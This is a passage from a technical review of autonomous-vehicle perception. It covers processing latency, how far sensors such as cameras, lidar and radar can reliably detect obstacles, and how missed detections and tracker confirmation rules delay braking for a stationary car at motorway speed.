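The industry's early targets were much shorter than these results. Lin and colleagues proposed 100 ms in 2018, and Liu, Wang and Zhao say the delay is usually expected to be under 150 ms. Apollo's average met both targets in the simulator, but its worst run missed both. On He and Shi's vehicle, even the fastest total was 320 ms.

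Liu, Wang and Zhao also tried to shorten the slow runs. Their version of Apollo prepares some results in advance, shares processors more flexibly and, when time is short, predicts the movements of nearby obstacles first. The average time fell from 74 to 52 ms and the worst case from 203 to 124 ms, and the changes prevented 93 percent of the accidents in their simulations. The priority for nearby obstacles applies only within 20 m, which can help in a city. But the example car needs 111 m to brake, so a stationary car on a motorway would get priority only when it was far too late to stop.

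### Accuracy against speed

A larger neural network usually finds more objects but takes longer over each frame. Which is safer depends on how many attempts the vehicle gets before it must brake. Zhang, Chong and Youcef-Toumi (2023), in *How Does Perception Affect Safety*, give a formula for this, written for robots that work alongside people. The chance of missing an object in every frame is:

P = (1 − R)^m

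R is the recall, the share of real objects that the detector finds in a single frame, and m is the number of frames it can process before it is too late.

Suppose the example car has 0.3 s to find the stationary car after allowing for planning and braking. A detector that needs 30 ms per frame gets ten attempts. If it finds the car in half of the frames, the chance that it misses every time is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1 percent. A more accurate detector that needs 100 ms per frame gets three attempts, and with a recall of 90 percent its chance of missing every time is also 0.1 percent. A detector that needs 300 ms gets one attempt and would have to find the car 99.9 percent of the time to do as well.

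This comparison makes the fast detector look better than it is because the formula assumes that every frame is an independent chance to detect the obstacle. In 30 ms the example car moves only 1 m, so the next picture is nearly the same. If the detector missed a dark car against a dark road in one frame, it will probably miss it in the next. In the extreme case where every frame gives the same result, the fast detector misses the car half of the time and the 100 ms detector misses it one time in ten. Real detectors lie somewhere between full independence and identical results, and a designer has to measure where, using the kinds of obstacle that matter.

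Running the large network on only part of the image can save time without switching to a weaker detector. Zhang and colleagues choose that part using the results from earlier frames. In their tests on video, this cut the network's computing time by up to 30 percent and their estimate of the collision probability in critical situations by 11 percent. Because the choice depends on earlier frames, the method is better suited to objects it has already detected than to ones that have just appeared.

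### Scoring a detector against the present

Standard tests of detectors compare the output with the input image and ignore how long the detector took. If the example car's detector takes 200 ms, the stationary car is 6.7 m closer than reported when the output arrives, and a car coming the other way at the same speed is 13.3 m closer.

Streaming perception is a way of scoring detectors that accounts for their processing delay. The test compares a detector's latest available output with the positions of all objects at a given moment, so a slow detector loses points even if it interpreted its image perfectly. The method was first used for objects in flat images. *Towards Latency-Aware 3D Streaming Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2025) extends it to three-dimensional positions estimated from camera images, using recordings from the public nuScenes driving dataset. The benchmark accounts for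 delays that vary from frame to frame, and its users can adjust the data rate to suit the computer they plan to use.

Detectors can compensate for their processing time by predicting where objects will be by the time processing ends. *CorrDiff* (2025) describes a detector that estimates object positions in several future frames and outputs the estimate that best matches the moment it finishes, so it uses a later frame when processing takes longer than usual.

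Prediction corrects the position of an object that the detector has already seen. It can't make up for the delay before the first detection, because no earlier frame shows the object. For the stationary car in the running example, a good streaming score would mean a more precise estimate of the car's distance, but the vehicle would still have travelled just as far before first detecting the car.

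A related approach calculates how fast a vehicle must process images in a given scene. Suppose everything except the wait for the next frame uses 0.5 s of the example car's 0.57 s budget, counting half of the brake build-up time. Frames must then be no more than 0.07 s apart, or about 15 a second. With braking at 7 m/s², the budget is 1.52 s, and one frame a second would be enough. Zhuyi, a model from researchers at NVIDIA, estimates the frame rate a driving scene needs so that a vehicle can direct its computing power accordingly.

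Liu, Wang and Zhao measured such limits directly in four simulated scenes. They held back the control command by a growing amount until the vehicle crashed:

| Scene | Speed | Distance | Longest delay without a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead brakes suddenly | 20 km/h | 10 m | 622 ms |
| Vehicle ahead brakes suddenly | 35 km/h | 10 m | 411 ms |
| Vehicle cuts in | 25 km/h | 4.7 m | 236 ms |
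| Cut-in from behind an obstruction | 25 km/h | 3.9 m | 160 ms |

Even at city speeds, the permissible delay varies by a factor of four. The researchers therefore propose setting a separate deadline for each object and giving each sensor frame the earliest deadline of any object it shows.

Such a deadline exists only for an object that the vehicle has already detected. On a road that appears empty, a low frame rate would delay the detection of a stationary car just coming into range. The minimum safe frame rate therefore has to allow for an obstacle at the edge of the detection range, even when the vehicle has detected none.

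### Measured reaction times

Published reaction times for automated vehicles often do not measure how quickly the vehicle reacts. Vassilev and colleagues, for example, state that automated vehicles react in 0.82 to 0.93 s on average, referring to Google and Mercedes-Benz vehicles in California. These figures are the reaction times of human test drivers. They come from Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, who analysed the reports that companies testing on California's roads had to file for September 2014 to November 2015. California's rules defined reaction time as the period from when the vehicle alerted the driver to a failure to when the driver took manual control.

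Dixit and colleagues found a mean driver reaction time of 0.83 s in 165 system failures at Google and 0.84 s in 487 at Mercedes-Benz. The range that Vassilev and colleagues quote matches the means of two much smaller groups in the same data, ten takeovers in bad weather (0.82 s) and eleven caused by other road users (0.93 s). These times exclude how long the vehicle took to notice the problem and how long the brakes took to work. Only 13 of the system failures happened on highways, where the mean was 1.0 s.

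A later road test supports the reading that these are human response times. In *Real-World Evaluation of the Impact of Automated Driving System Technology* (2021), drivers with nothing else to do responded to a takeover request after 0.82 s at 30 km/h and 0.76 s at 50 km/h. When a task occupied their eyes and hands, they took 1.59 s and 1.35 s at those speeds.

Vassilev and colleagues add that the reaction time can reach 8 s "due to system disengagement", which also concerns a handover rather than ordinary braking. The mistake doesn't affect their stopping distances, because they calculate those with a human reaction time of 1 s. But 0.83 s would be the wrong value for a machine's total delay in the stopping-distance formula, because it omits detection and braking and includes a human response.

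*openACC* (2020) estimates the response times of 11 commercial adaptive cruise control systems, a form of driver assistance that keeps a set gap to the vehicle ahead. They ranged from 1.6 s for a Hyundai Ioniq to 2.6 s for a BMW X5. At 120 km/h, a car travels 53 m in 1.6 s and 87 m in 2.6 s. The estimates come from ordinary motorway following, where a gentle response is more comfortable, so they don't show how fast the same cars would react in an emergency.

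The Mcity tests come closest to measuring a reaction time for automated driving software. Liu and colleagues measured the time from when the other road user began its manoeuvre, for example when a pedestrian stepped out, to when Autoware.Universe began to brake. They rated anything under 0.7 s as fast and anything over 1.5 s as slow, based on how quickly human drivers brake when they expect to and when they are surprised. Autoware.Universe received every road user's true position, so the times exclude sensing and detection delays.

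The program could respond late even with perfect information. In a separate simulated test, it had right of way in a roundabout and responded to a merging vehicle only once that vehicle had entered its path. A faster computer won't make the program brake sooner if the software doesn't yet treat a road user as a reason to brake.

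## How far away an obstacle can be reliably detected

The running example assumes that the automated car first detects the stationary car at 130 m. If it detects the stationary car at 120 m instead, with the same 0.5 s delay, it hits that car at 32 km/h. The real detection distance varies with the obstacle and the conditions, and a bend, a crest or a vehicle ahead can shorten it further.

### Why detection weakens with distance

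An object twice as far away looks half as wide and half as tall, so it fills a quarter of the area in a camera image. Lidar sends out its beams at fixed angles, so a quarter as many hit an object at twice the distance.

The table below applies this to a car 1.8 m wide and 1.5 m tall, seen from behind, and a pedestrian 0.5 m wide and 1.7 m tall. The camera is one that *TruckDrive* (Ghilotti, Palladin and colleagues, 2026) used to record a dataset on American highways. Its 3,848 by 2,168 pixels cover 52.8° by 28.9°, or about 73 pixels per degree horizontally. The lidar is an Ouster OS1-128, which has 128 beams over a vertical angle of 45° and a maximum range of 120 m, according to *M2S-RoAD* (2025), a study of road damage. Its points are 0.35° apart vertically and, at 2,048 measurements per turn, 0.18° horizontally.

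| Object | Distance | Camera pixels (width × height) | Lidar beams on the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 50 m | 150 × 129 | 57 |
| Car | 130 m | 58 × 50 | 8 |
| Car | 250 m | 30 × 26 | 2 |
| Pedestrian | 50 m | 42 × 146 | 18 |
| Pedestrian | 130 m | 16 × 56 | 3 |
| Pedestrian | 250 m | 8 × 29 | 1 at most |

At 130 and 250 m the object is beyond this lidar's maximum range, so those beams would probably return no usable echo. The camera figures are also optimistic, because software often shrinks the image to save computing time. The camera-based models that Ghilotti and colleagues tested had to shrink it threefold, leaving the car about 19 by 17 pixels at 130 m.

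The number of lidar points on an object can fall faster with distance than the inverse-square rule predicts. *CLOCs-R* (Beuck, Nguyen and Dhakal, 2026) describes one recorded scene in which a car at 14 m received about 2,000 points and a car at 63 m received 39. The rule predicts about 99 for the second car.

Radar has a range of 250 m or more, but it has trouble distinguishing a stopped car from other stationary objects. It measures how fast an object approaches, and a stopped car approaches at the same speed as signs, barriers and bridges. In the recordings that Beuck and colleagues used, about 90 percent of the radar echoes from places without a labelled road user came from stationary things. Software that discards stationary echoes also discards those from stopped cars.

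Height would distinguish a car from a bridge, but most automotive radars do not measure it reliably. If a car has stopped directly under a bridge with 5 m of clearance, the angle between the car's roof and the underside of the bridge, seen from a radar 0.5 m above the road, is 4° at 50 m, 1.5° at 130 m and 0.8° at 250 m. Newer radars measure height, but they still produce a hundred to a thousand times fewer points per frame than lidar, according to *AevaScenes* (Narasimhan, Vhavle and colleagues, 2026).

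### Declared range and reliable distance

The declared detection range is the distance a manufacturer states for its sensing system. *You Shall Not Pass* (Bauske and Fleig, 2025) lists typical ranges of up to 200 m for radar and lidar and 250 m for cameras.

A lidar's quoted range applies to a particular target. The echo weakens with the square of the distance and is proportional to the share of light the target reflects, so the range grows with the square root of that share. A lidar that can just register an echo from a white panel reflecting 80 percent of the light at 200 m would register one from a black surface reflecting 10 percent only out to 71 m. The software still has to recognise an obstacle in the echo.

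Researchers usually report something else: how many of the objects in a test dataset a detector finds at each distance. Beuck and colleagues trained SECOND, an established lidar detector, on daytime recordings in clear weather and measured its recall for cars:

| Distance | Share of cars found |
|---|---|
| 0–30 m | 98.7% |
| 30–50 m | 92.0% |
| 50–100 m | 85.8% |
| 100–200 m | 65.0% |

These figures overstate reliable detection in one respect, because a car counted as found if any of the detector's 100 best guesses in that frame overlapped it sufficiently, however low the detector's confidence. A vehicle that braked for every such guess would brake constantly. But some missed cars may have been largely hidden behind other traffic and posed no danger. Most of the cars beyond 50 m also came from about two minutes of city driving, so the percentages may not apply to motorways.

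Much of the decline comes from missing lidar echoes. In a separate set of recordings, 49 percent of the cars at 100 to 200 m had no lidar points, so software that relies on lidar alone can't find them. Adding radar barely helped beyond 50 m.

The stopping-distance formula requires a stricter figure, the reliable detection distance, within which the system detects a given kind of obstacle every time under stated conditions. A detector that misses 14 percent of cars at 50 to 100 m may miss the one in the lane, and the obstacle may be harder to see than a car.

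The safe speed depends heavily on which detection range is used. With a delay of 0.5 s and braking at 5 m/s², a car that relies on a declared range of 200 m could drive at 152 km/h. If it relies on the 100 m within which a detector finds most cars, it could drive at 105 km/h. If the system consistently detects a pedestrian in dark clothing only within 50 m, the safe speed is 72 km/h. A car travelling at 120 km/h that first detected the pedestrian at 50 m would hit them at 100 km/h.

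### Detection beyond 150 m

Heavy trucks need the longest detection range. Ghilotti and colleagues at the self-driving truck developer Torc Robotics and Princeton University say that a fully loaded truck needs 150 to 200 m to stop from 120 km/h. Braking at 5 m/s² takes 111 m of that distance, which leaves 1.2 to 2.7 s for the total delay before braking.

Their truck carried lidars with a stated range of 400 m, and they labelled objects in its camera images up to 1,000 m away. They trained existing detectors on about 140,000 frames and tested them on another 25,000. The table gives the detectors' mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that rises when a detector finds more of the real objects and falls when it reports false ones, so a score of 43 does not mean that the detector found 43 percent of the objects.

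| Detector | Sensor | 0–50 m | 50–150 m | 150–250 m | Over 250 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO, position in the image | camera | 64 | 55 | 43 | 15 |
| YOLO11x, position in the image | camera | 36 | 29 | 8 | 2 |
| Far3D, position on the road | camera | 36 | 11 | 0.3 | – |
| TransFusion-L, position on the road | lidar | 30 | 22 | 22 | – |
| BEVFusion, position on the road | lidar and camera | 32 | 23 | 23 | – |

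To brake for an obstacle, a vehicle has to know the obstacle's position on the road. Far3D has to estimate that position from images alone and almost never succeeds beyond 150 m. The two detectors that use lidar do no worse at 150 to 250 m than at 50 to 150 m, but they score only 22 or 23 at the distances where a truck at 120 km/h has to detect an obstacle. The lidar's declared range of 400 m is about twice the stopping distance and does not reflect this weakness.

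*Telescope* (Ewen, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026), from a second group at Torc and Princeton, tried to improve detection by magnifying the distant part of the image and shrinking the nearby part. Beyond 250 m, its detector scored 33, compared with 19 for the best existing detector tested. Most of the gain came from a stronger image-recognition network and a better training method, which reached 29 without magnification. Magnification also reduced accuracy nearby, where the score fell from 69 to 61. At 150 to 250 m, Telescope scored 34, less than the 43 that Ghilotti and colleagues obtained with DINO, although the two tests may differ in image size and training.

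Ewen and colleagues say that trucks must detect objects more than 500 m away to have enough room to brake, but they too give a stopping distance of 150 to 200 m. The extra range is useful for planning a lane change or slowing down gently.

Narasimhan and colleagues recorded their data with a lidar from Aeva, where most of them work. It measures the speed of each point along the line of sight as well as its distance, and Aeva rates the long-range version at 400 m. They trained the same detectors with and without the speed measurements. These are the scores for TransFusion using a single frame, on a scale from 0 to 1:

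| Objects | Input | 0–100 m | 100–200 m | 200–400 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | without speed | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| Vehicles | with speed | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Pedestrians | without speed | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.00 |
| Pedestrians | with speed | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.15 |

The highest pedestrian score any detector achieved at 200 to 400 m was 0.33, using speed measurements and five combined frames. Collecting five frames takes half a second, during which the example car travels 17 m. The test also excluded every object with fewer than five lidar points, which left out the pedestrians who are hardest to detect.

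Speed measurements are most useful for moving objects. Narasimhan and colleagues also tested a simple method that looks only for points moving faster than 0.7 m/s. Within 100 m, it scored 0.61 for moving vehicles and 0.23 for all vehicles. It could not detect the stationary car in the running example at any distance.

### Darkness, weather and small objects

Lidar and radar emit their own signals, so darkness affects them little. A camera can detect lit tail lights from far away, but it can see an unlit car only by the streetlight and headlight that the car reflects. If a camera detects an unlit car at 60 m, the safe speed by the same formula is 80 km/h. In 2024, two Fords using driver assistance hit stationary vehicles at night, and both crashes were fatal.

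Adding radar can help at night. Beuck and colleagues report that in earlier tests on the same dataset, it raised a lidar detector's score for objects beyond 75 m from 0.464 to 0.550. In heavy rain, adding radar made detection worse, which the dataset's creators attributed to their simple method of combining the sensors.

Rain, fog and snow scatter laser pulses, which shortens lidar's range and creates false points, according to *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026). Fog weakens the light on the way out and again on the way back. When visibility is 200 m, a beam of visible light keeps about 5 percent of its strength over that distance. If laser light fades at the same rate, an echo from a car at 130 m returns with 2 percent of the strength it would have in clear air.

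Narasimhan and colleagues say that fog barely degrades their type of lidar, but their evidence is a single foggy scene. Bad weather degrades radar less than lidar. In a heavy-snow test cited by Beuck and colleagues, a radar detector scored 44.5 and a lidar detector scored 29.7.

Small objects are hard to detect even in good conditions. A tyre lying flat on the road is about 0.2 m high, and at 130 m the Ouster lidar's rows of beams are 0.8 m apart, so a single rotation has roughly a one in four chance of hitting the tyre. Some driving software also divides the road into cells too coarse for such an object. Ghilotti and colleagues had to use cells 1.25 m wide to fit a 250 m area into one planning model's memory. Across all distances, Telescope scored 65 for cars, 45 for people and 40 for debris.

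### Blocked lines of sight

On many roads, something blocks a sensor's view at less than its maximum range. In a bend, a wall or hedge on the inside cuts off the view of the road ahead. If the bend has radius R and the wall stands a distance m from the centre of the lane, the view is about √(8Rm) long. For the 700 m radius bend in the earlier braking example, a barrier 3 m from the lane centre limits the view to 130 m.

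On a crest, the heights of the sensor and the object can change the distance at which the object comes into view by tens of metres. At 121 km/h, American road designers require a driver to have a 250 m view of an object 0.61 m high. On a crest that just meets this requirement, the top of a tyre 0.2 m high comes into view at 204 m for the driver, 159 m for a radar 0.5 m above the road, and 248 m for a lidar at 1.84 m.

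Maps can supply part of this information in advance. Bauske and Fleig's assistant for country roads uses map data to estimate how far the driver can see and warns against overtaking when that distance is too short. Overtaking can require up to 900 m of clear view, far beyond the range of any current car sensor. An automated vehicle could use the same data to slow down before a bend or crest, although a map does not show parked vans or the traffic ahead.

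A vehicle ahead can also hide an obstacle until the last moment, in which case a sensor with a longer range makes no difference. Suppose the example car follows another car at 120 km/h with a two-second gap of 67 m. The car in front swerves around a stationary car just before hitting it, when the example car is about 71 m from the stationary car. If the example car brakes after a 0.5 s delay, it hits the stationary car at 86 km/h when braking at 5 m/s² and at 41 km/h when braking at 9 m/s². To stop in time at 5 m/s², it would have needed a gap of about 123 m, or 3.7 s.

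Vehicles could also share what their sensors detect. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Cooperative Perception for Occlusion Risk Mitigation*, used recorded city traffic to estimate the risk from road users that cannot see each other. When only connected vehicles shared information, 75 to 90 percent of vehicles had to be connected to reduce the risk substantially. When connected vehicles also warned unconnected ones, connecting 25 percent of vehicles reduced the risk more than connecting 75 percent did without those warnings.

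Some objects remain hard to detect even with shared sensor data. In tests of shared lidar data, *Class-Adaptive Cooperative Perception for Multi-Class LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in V2X Systems* (2026) found pedestrian detection scores of only about 10 to 16 percent at every distance, because a person reflects few lidar points even nearby.

### Looking again at selected parts of the image

When the view is clear, computing power may limit how far away an obstacle can be detected. A stationary car at 130 m is 58 pixels wide in the full image from the truck camera described above. It is only 14 pixels wide if software shrinks the image to 960 pixels across, and 5 if the image is shrunk to 320. Searching the full image in every frame takes far more computation than searching a smaller one.

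Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Check Your Blind Spots*, propose searching in detail only where an undetected object would change the vehicle's braking:

1. A detector searches the whole image, shrunk to 320 pixels on its long side.
2. The braking software calculates how hard the vehicle must brake for the detected objects. It keeps its speed below 1 m/s², slows down from 1 m/s² and brakes hard from 3.5 m/s².
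3. The program adds an imaginary vehicle at many positions on the road ahead, one at a time, and records where it would make the vehicle brake harder.
4. The detector searches the part of the image that contains those positions again at higher resolution, equivalent to a 960-pixel image. It also checks the objects that caused the current braking, in case they are false detections or further away than they seemed.

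The program repeats the last two steps until there is nothing new to check, up to three times. It sets the area to check based on speed, without estimating where objects are likely to be. At 36 km/h, stopping for a stationary object requires braking at 1 m/s² if the object is 50 m away and at 3.5 m/s² if it is 14 m away. A vehicle that is keeping its speed therefore has to check about 50 m of its path, and one that is already slowing down only about 14 m.

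Pham Cong and colleagues prove that, for certain kinds of braking software, the method always leads to the same decision as searching the whole 960-pixel image. The proof assumes that the detector finds the same objects in a cut-out as in the full image, and that the cut-outs cover every relevant position. Real images meet these conditions only approximately.

In tests on three sets of driving recordings, the method made the same decision as the full 960-pixel search in 97.5 to 98.7 percent of frames, while the 320-pixel search alone did so in 79 to 93 percent. The method needed 19 billion calculations per frame on average, compared with 65 billion for the full 960-pixel search and 190 billion for the original images. Each extra round adds delay, but limiting the method to one round gave almost the same agreement.

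Most frames require no braking, so high overall agreement is easy to achieve. In the 10 to 24 percent of frames that did require braking, the method agreed with the full search about 95 to 96 percent of the time. Shrinking the whole image to 512 pixels took more computation and reached 88 to 91 percent agreement.

The method also found 41 to 75 percent of the objects requiring braking that the 320-pixel search had missed. That was 85 to 97 percent of the missed objects that the full 960-pixel search could find. It found only 24 to 45 percent of the missed pedestrians and cyclists.

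The method's accuracy depends on the detector that does the second search. On average across the three datasets, a vehicle using the method never braked in 35 percent of episodes where the labelled objects required braking. With the full search, the figure was 32 percent, but the vehicle braked unnecessarily more often. In 465 simulated drives, avoidable collisions occurred in 0.4 percent with the method and 1.1 percent with the full search, a difference too small to be conclusive.

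In the main tests, the braking software considered only objects within 80 m, but the example car needs 111 m to brake from 120 km/h. When Pham Cong and colleagues doubled the vehicle's speed and removed the distance limit, the method's lead over the 512-pixel search grew from 1–3 percentage points to 5–10. A second search of selected areas may therefore help more at motorway speeds, but the recordings came from ordinary driving at lower speeds, and the vehicle can act only on what the second search finds.

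## Obstacles that are detected in some frames and missed in others

In the running example, the sensors detect the stationary car at 130 m and never lose it. In practice, sensors miss obstacles in some frames. The software usually needs several detections before it brakes, so each miss during that wait delays braking. A longer run of misses can also make the software lose an object it was already tracking, along with its estimate of the object's speed.

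### Why distant objects flicker

Most detectors process each frame separately. They give every possible object a confidence score between 0 and 1 and report only those above a threshold. *ALBIREO* (Taherin, Cano and colleagues, 2026) sets this threshold at 0.5. A nearby car might score 0.95 in every frame, so it is still reported when the image changes slightly. A distant car might score between 0.4 and 0.6, and then a little motion blur, a change of light or a partly hidden bumper can push its score below the threshold.

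The same thing happens with lidar. At 100 m, the beam rows of the Ouster lidar described earlier are 0.6 m apart, so two or three rows hit a car 1.5 m tall. With five or six points in each row, the car returns between 10 and 18 points. If the automated vehicle pitches slightly on an uneven road, the number of points changes from one rotation of the lidar to the next.

A lower threshold would keep the distant car in view more often, but the detector would also report more objects that aren't there.

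### How a tracker follows an object

A tracker is the program that links detections from successive frames into a running record of each object, called a track. For every new frame it goes through the same steps:

1. It predicts where each known object should be by now, from the object's last position and speed. Most trackers use a Kalman filter for this, a standard method that combines a prediction with a new measurement and gives more weight to whichever is less uncertain.
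2. It matches the new detections to the predicted positions, usually by distance or overlap.
3. It corrects the position and speed of every track that has a match.
4. It starts a tentative track for each detection without a match, and confirms that track after a set number of further detections.
5. It carries tracks without a match forward on the prediction alone, and deletes them after a set time or number of misses.

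Trackers differ widely in how many detections they need to confirm an object and how many misses they allow before deleting it. The pipeline in *A Multi-Modal Perception Pipeline for Object Detection and Tracking in Autonomous Racing* (Malvezzi, Pestarino and colleagues, 2026) confirms an object after three to five detections. The tracker in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) deletes an object after nine misses in a row.

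A tracker that deletes tracks quickly and confirms them slowly lengthens the gaps caused by missed detections. If it drops a confirmed car after a single miss, the car returns as a tentative track that must be confirmed again, so one missed frame can hide the car from the braking software for several frames.

### The cost of a lost track

One lidar or camera frame shows where an object is, but usually not how fast it is moving, so the tracker has to estimate speed from successive positions. If each measured position is off by about 0.3 m, a speed calculated from two frames 0.1 s apart is off by about 4 m/s. With five frames, the error falls to about 1 m/s. When the tracker deletes a track, it loses that accuracy and has to start again from two positions.

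Malvezzi and colleagues' tracker gives every new object the speed of its own car, because race cars normally travel at similar speeds. For a stopped car this is the worst possible guess, since an object moving at the same speed is not getting any closer and gives no reason to brake. The team tested the case on a Formula 1 circuit in Abu Dhabi, with a real race car approaching a stationary one at nearly 60 m/s (216 km/h):

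| Time after first detection | Distance | Estimated speed of the stopped car |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | about 80 m | same as the approaching car |
| 150 ms (track confirmed) | 68.8 m | 6.6 m/s |
| 350 ms | 57.4 m | almost 0 |

At 120 km/h, the example car covers 11.7 m in 350 ms, more than half of the 18.9 m available for its whole delay. Its speed estimate might also settle more slowly than the race car's, because the race car had radar, which measures speed directly. In a separate 315-second chase, the typical speed error rose from 0.77 to 1.43 m/s when the team left the radar out.

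A lost track also erases the path an object has followed, which matters most when the object is crossing the road. Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) tested this with Apollo in a simulator in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*. They gave Apollo a list of objects instead of sensor data. As a pedestrian crossed the road, Apollo received the pedestrian's position in every frame, but with a set probability it lost the link to the previous frame and treated the pedestrian as a new object.

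Piazzoni and colleagues tested a failure modelled on the 2018 crash in Tempe. The detector never missed the pedestrian in this test, but collisions became more likely as the probability of the failure rose. When that probability approached 0.5, Apollo could no longer estimate the pedestrian's speed, so it did not predict that their paths would cross and did not brake.

### The confirmation delay

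Confirmation rules exist to prevent phantom braking, and their cost in time is easy to calculate. Suppose the software requires k detections in a row, and the detector finds the object in each frame with probability p. To reach k in a row, the detector must first reach k − 1 and then succeed once more, and if it fails it starts again from zero. The average number of frames is therefore:

E = 1/p + 1/p² + … + 1/pᵏ = (1 − pᵏ) / ((1 − p)pᵏ)

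For three detections in a row at p = 0.5, this gives 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 frames. The table shows the average wait at ten frames a second and the distance the example car covers in that time. The last column is for a more lenient rule that needs three detections in total, with any number of misses in between, and takes 3/p frames on average.

| Chance of detection per frame | Three in a row | Distance at 120 km/h | Five in a row | Three in total |
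|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.30 s | 10 m | 0.50 s | 0.30 s |
| 0.9 | 0.37 s | 12 m | 0.69 s | 0.33 s |
| 0.8 | 0.48 s | 16 m | 1.03 s | 0.38 s |
| 0.7 | 0.64 s | 21 m | 1.65 s | 0.43 s |
| 0.6 | 0.91 s | 30 m | 2.97 s | 0.50 s |
| 0.5 | 1.40 s | 47 m | 6.20 s | 0.60 s |

The vehicle has to wait for the first frame in each count anyway, so the rule adds one frame less than the table shows, but the example car's budget is only 0.57 s. At p = 0.9, the wait leaves about 0.2 s for computing and for the brakes. At p = 0.7, the wait alone is longer than the budget. At p = 0.5, the example car would hit the stationary car at 60 km/h even if the rest of the delay were zero.

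These are averages, and some approaches take much longer. With p = 0.9, the detector still has not detected the obstacle in three consecutive frames after five frames (half a second) in 13 percent of approaches. With p = 0.5, the figure is 75 percent.

The calculation overestimates the wait because p, the probability of detection in each frame, rises as the car gets closer. If p rises steadily from 0.5 at 130 m to 0.9 at 80 m, the average wait for three detections in a row falls from 14 frames to about 8. The car travels 26 m in those 0.8 s, which is still more than the budget.

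The lenient rule in the last column saves the most time where the detector is weakest, but it lets more false alarms through. If roadside clutter triggers a false detection in one frame out of ten, the chance of three in a row within six frames is 0.4 percent, and the chance of at least three in total is 1.6 percent.

A camera running at 30 frames per second would capture 14 frames in 0.47 s, but frames that close together are not independent chances to detect the car.

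### Misses that come in runs

Many safety calculations nevertheless treat frames as independent, including Zhang and colleagues' formula for the chance of missing an object in all m available frames. At constant speed, m is the distance remaining after the robot's response time divided by the distance the robot travels while the detector processes one frame. Errors in the placement of the detector's bounding box further shorten the remaining distance. The formula requires only one detection, so it leaves out any wait for confirmation.

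*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) applies similar reasoning to aviation. Software on a taxiing aircraft must detect a particular airport sign with a probability of at least 0.9998. The sign counts as detected if the software finds it in at least a set number of images, and the calculation treats each image as an independent trial.

Missed detections often share a cause that lasts longer than one frame. *The missing link* (2021), on how to argue that a perception system is safe, contrasts errors caused by rain with errors caused by an oncoming car's reflective surface. Raindrops fall differently in every frame, so an error in one frame is little help in predicting the next, whereas the car's surface stays the same and causes the error every time. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) describes independent errors as the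 most optimistic case and recommends assuming that errors occur together unless there is a strong argument that they do not.

A simple model shows how much is at stake. Let the detector switch between two states, one in which it finds the object and one in which it misses it. This is a two-state Markov chain, in which the chance of switching depends only on the current state. Set the recall at 90 percent and let the misses come in runs that average ten frames. The chance of a miss in any given frame is 0.1, and after a miss the chance of another is 0.9:

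| Misses in a row | Independent misses | Misses in runs averaging ten frames |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 9% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 3.9% |
| 14 | 0.000000000001% | 2.5% |

Both detectors have the same recall, so an ordinary test that counts detected objects gives them the same score. In the row for ten misses, the gap lasts one second, during which the example car travels 33 m. The row for 14 misses comes from the stopped-car scenario in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, where the tracker drops the stopped car after nine misses and another five lead to a crash.

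When confirmation requires three detections in a row, runs of misses raise the average wait only from 0.37 to 0.43 s, so a test that measured only the average would show almost no difference between the two detectors. But the wait depends on when the approach begins. Nine approaches in ten begin while the detector can find the car, and confirmation then takes about 0.3 s. The other one in ten begins during a run of misses, and confirmation then takes 1.3 s on average, during which the vehicle travels 44 m.

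False alarms persist as well, which weakens the main argument for confirmation rules. Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, describe a recording in which a bicycle, a signpost and some barrier poles together looked like a car for several frames, until the viewing angle changed. The detector gave the false car a confidence of about 0.15. But in their worked example, after four such detections in a row, a tracker that assumes independent errors calculates a 99.8 percent probability that the car is real.

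### How long real gaps last

Motro and Ghosh also give an example from KITTI, a public dataset of real driving, in which the detector missed a car ahead in three consecutive frames after the tracker had been following it for some time. They attribute the misses to the car's distance and to black surfaces, which absorb laser light.

After three missed frames, a tracker's confidence that a car exists depends on whether it treats misses as independent. Suppose its confidence starts at 99.9 percent and it assumes a 5 percent chance of missing a real car in any frame. If it treats misses as independent, three in a row have a probability of 1 in 8,000. That is lower than the initial 1-in-1,000 probability that there was no car, so its confidence falls to 11 percent. If it assumes that misses tend to persist, its confidence falls only to 87.5 percent, and it is more likely to recognise the car when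 it is detected again.

Gaps in detection are common in city traffic. Taherin and colleagues ran three detectors on 200 dashcam clips with frames 0.2 s apart. Depending on the detector, 56 to 61 percent of processed frames lacked a match for at least one object the software had already confirmed. The share for a single visible car must be much lower, because some of those objects had probably left the scene or disappeared behind others, and a busy street has many objects that could be missed.

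Distance also affects how often tracks break. In *A2RL Vmax* (2026), a dataset from autonomous races, broken tracks were relatively rare within 80 m, even though more than half of the tracked data came from that range. The stationary car in the running example is well beyond 80 m when the example car has to begin braking. Sharp turns by the sensing car also broke tracks in the dataset, because the other cars then seemed to jump sideways faster than the tracker's Kalman filter could follow.

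*nuScenes* (2019) introduced two direct measures of detection gaps, the time until an object is first detected and the longest gap in its track, on the reasoning that many short interruptions may be more acceptable than losing an object for several seconds. Later work such as *PolarMOT* (2022) reports both. They are averages over all tracks, and an object that the tracker never finds counts with its full duration. A safety calculation needs the share of gaps that last longer than the vehicle can tolerate, which an average does not provide.

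A test that ignores single missed frames can hide delays in confirming an obstacle. *Checklist to Define the Identification of TP, FP, and FN Object Detections* (2023) allows a test to ignore a single missed frame if the miss demonstrably has no effect on the driving task. This is often reasonable for a car the tracker has already confirmed, because the tracker bridges the gap. But if the car is still tentative and the tracker requires three detections in a row, a miss after two detections restarts the count, and none of those three frames counts toward confirmation.

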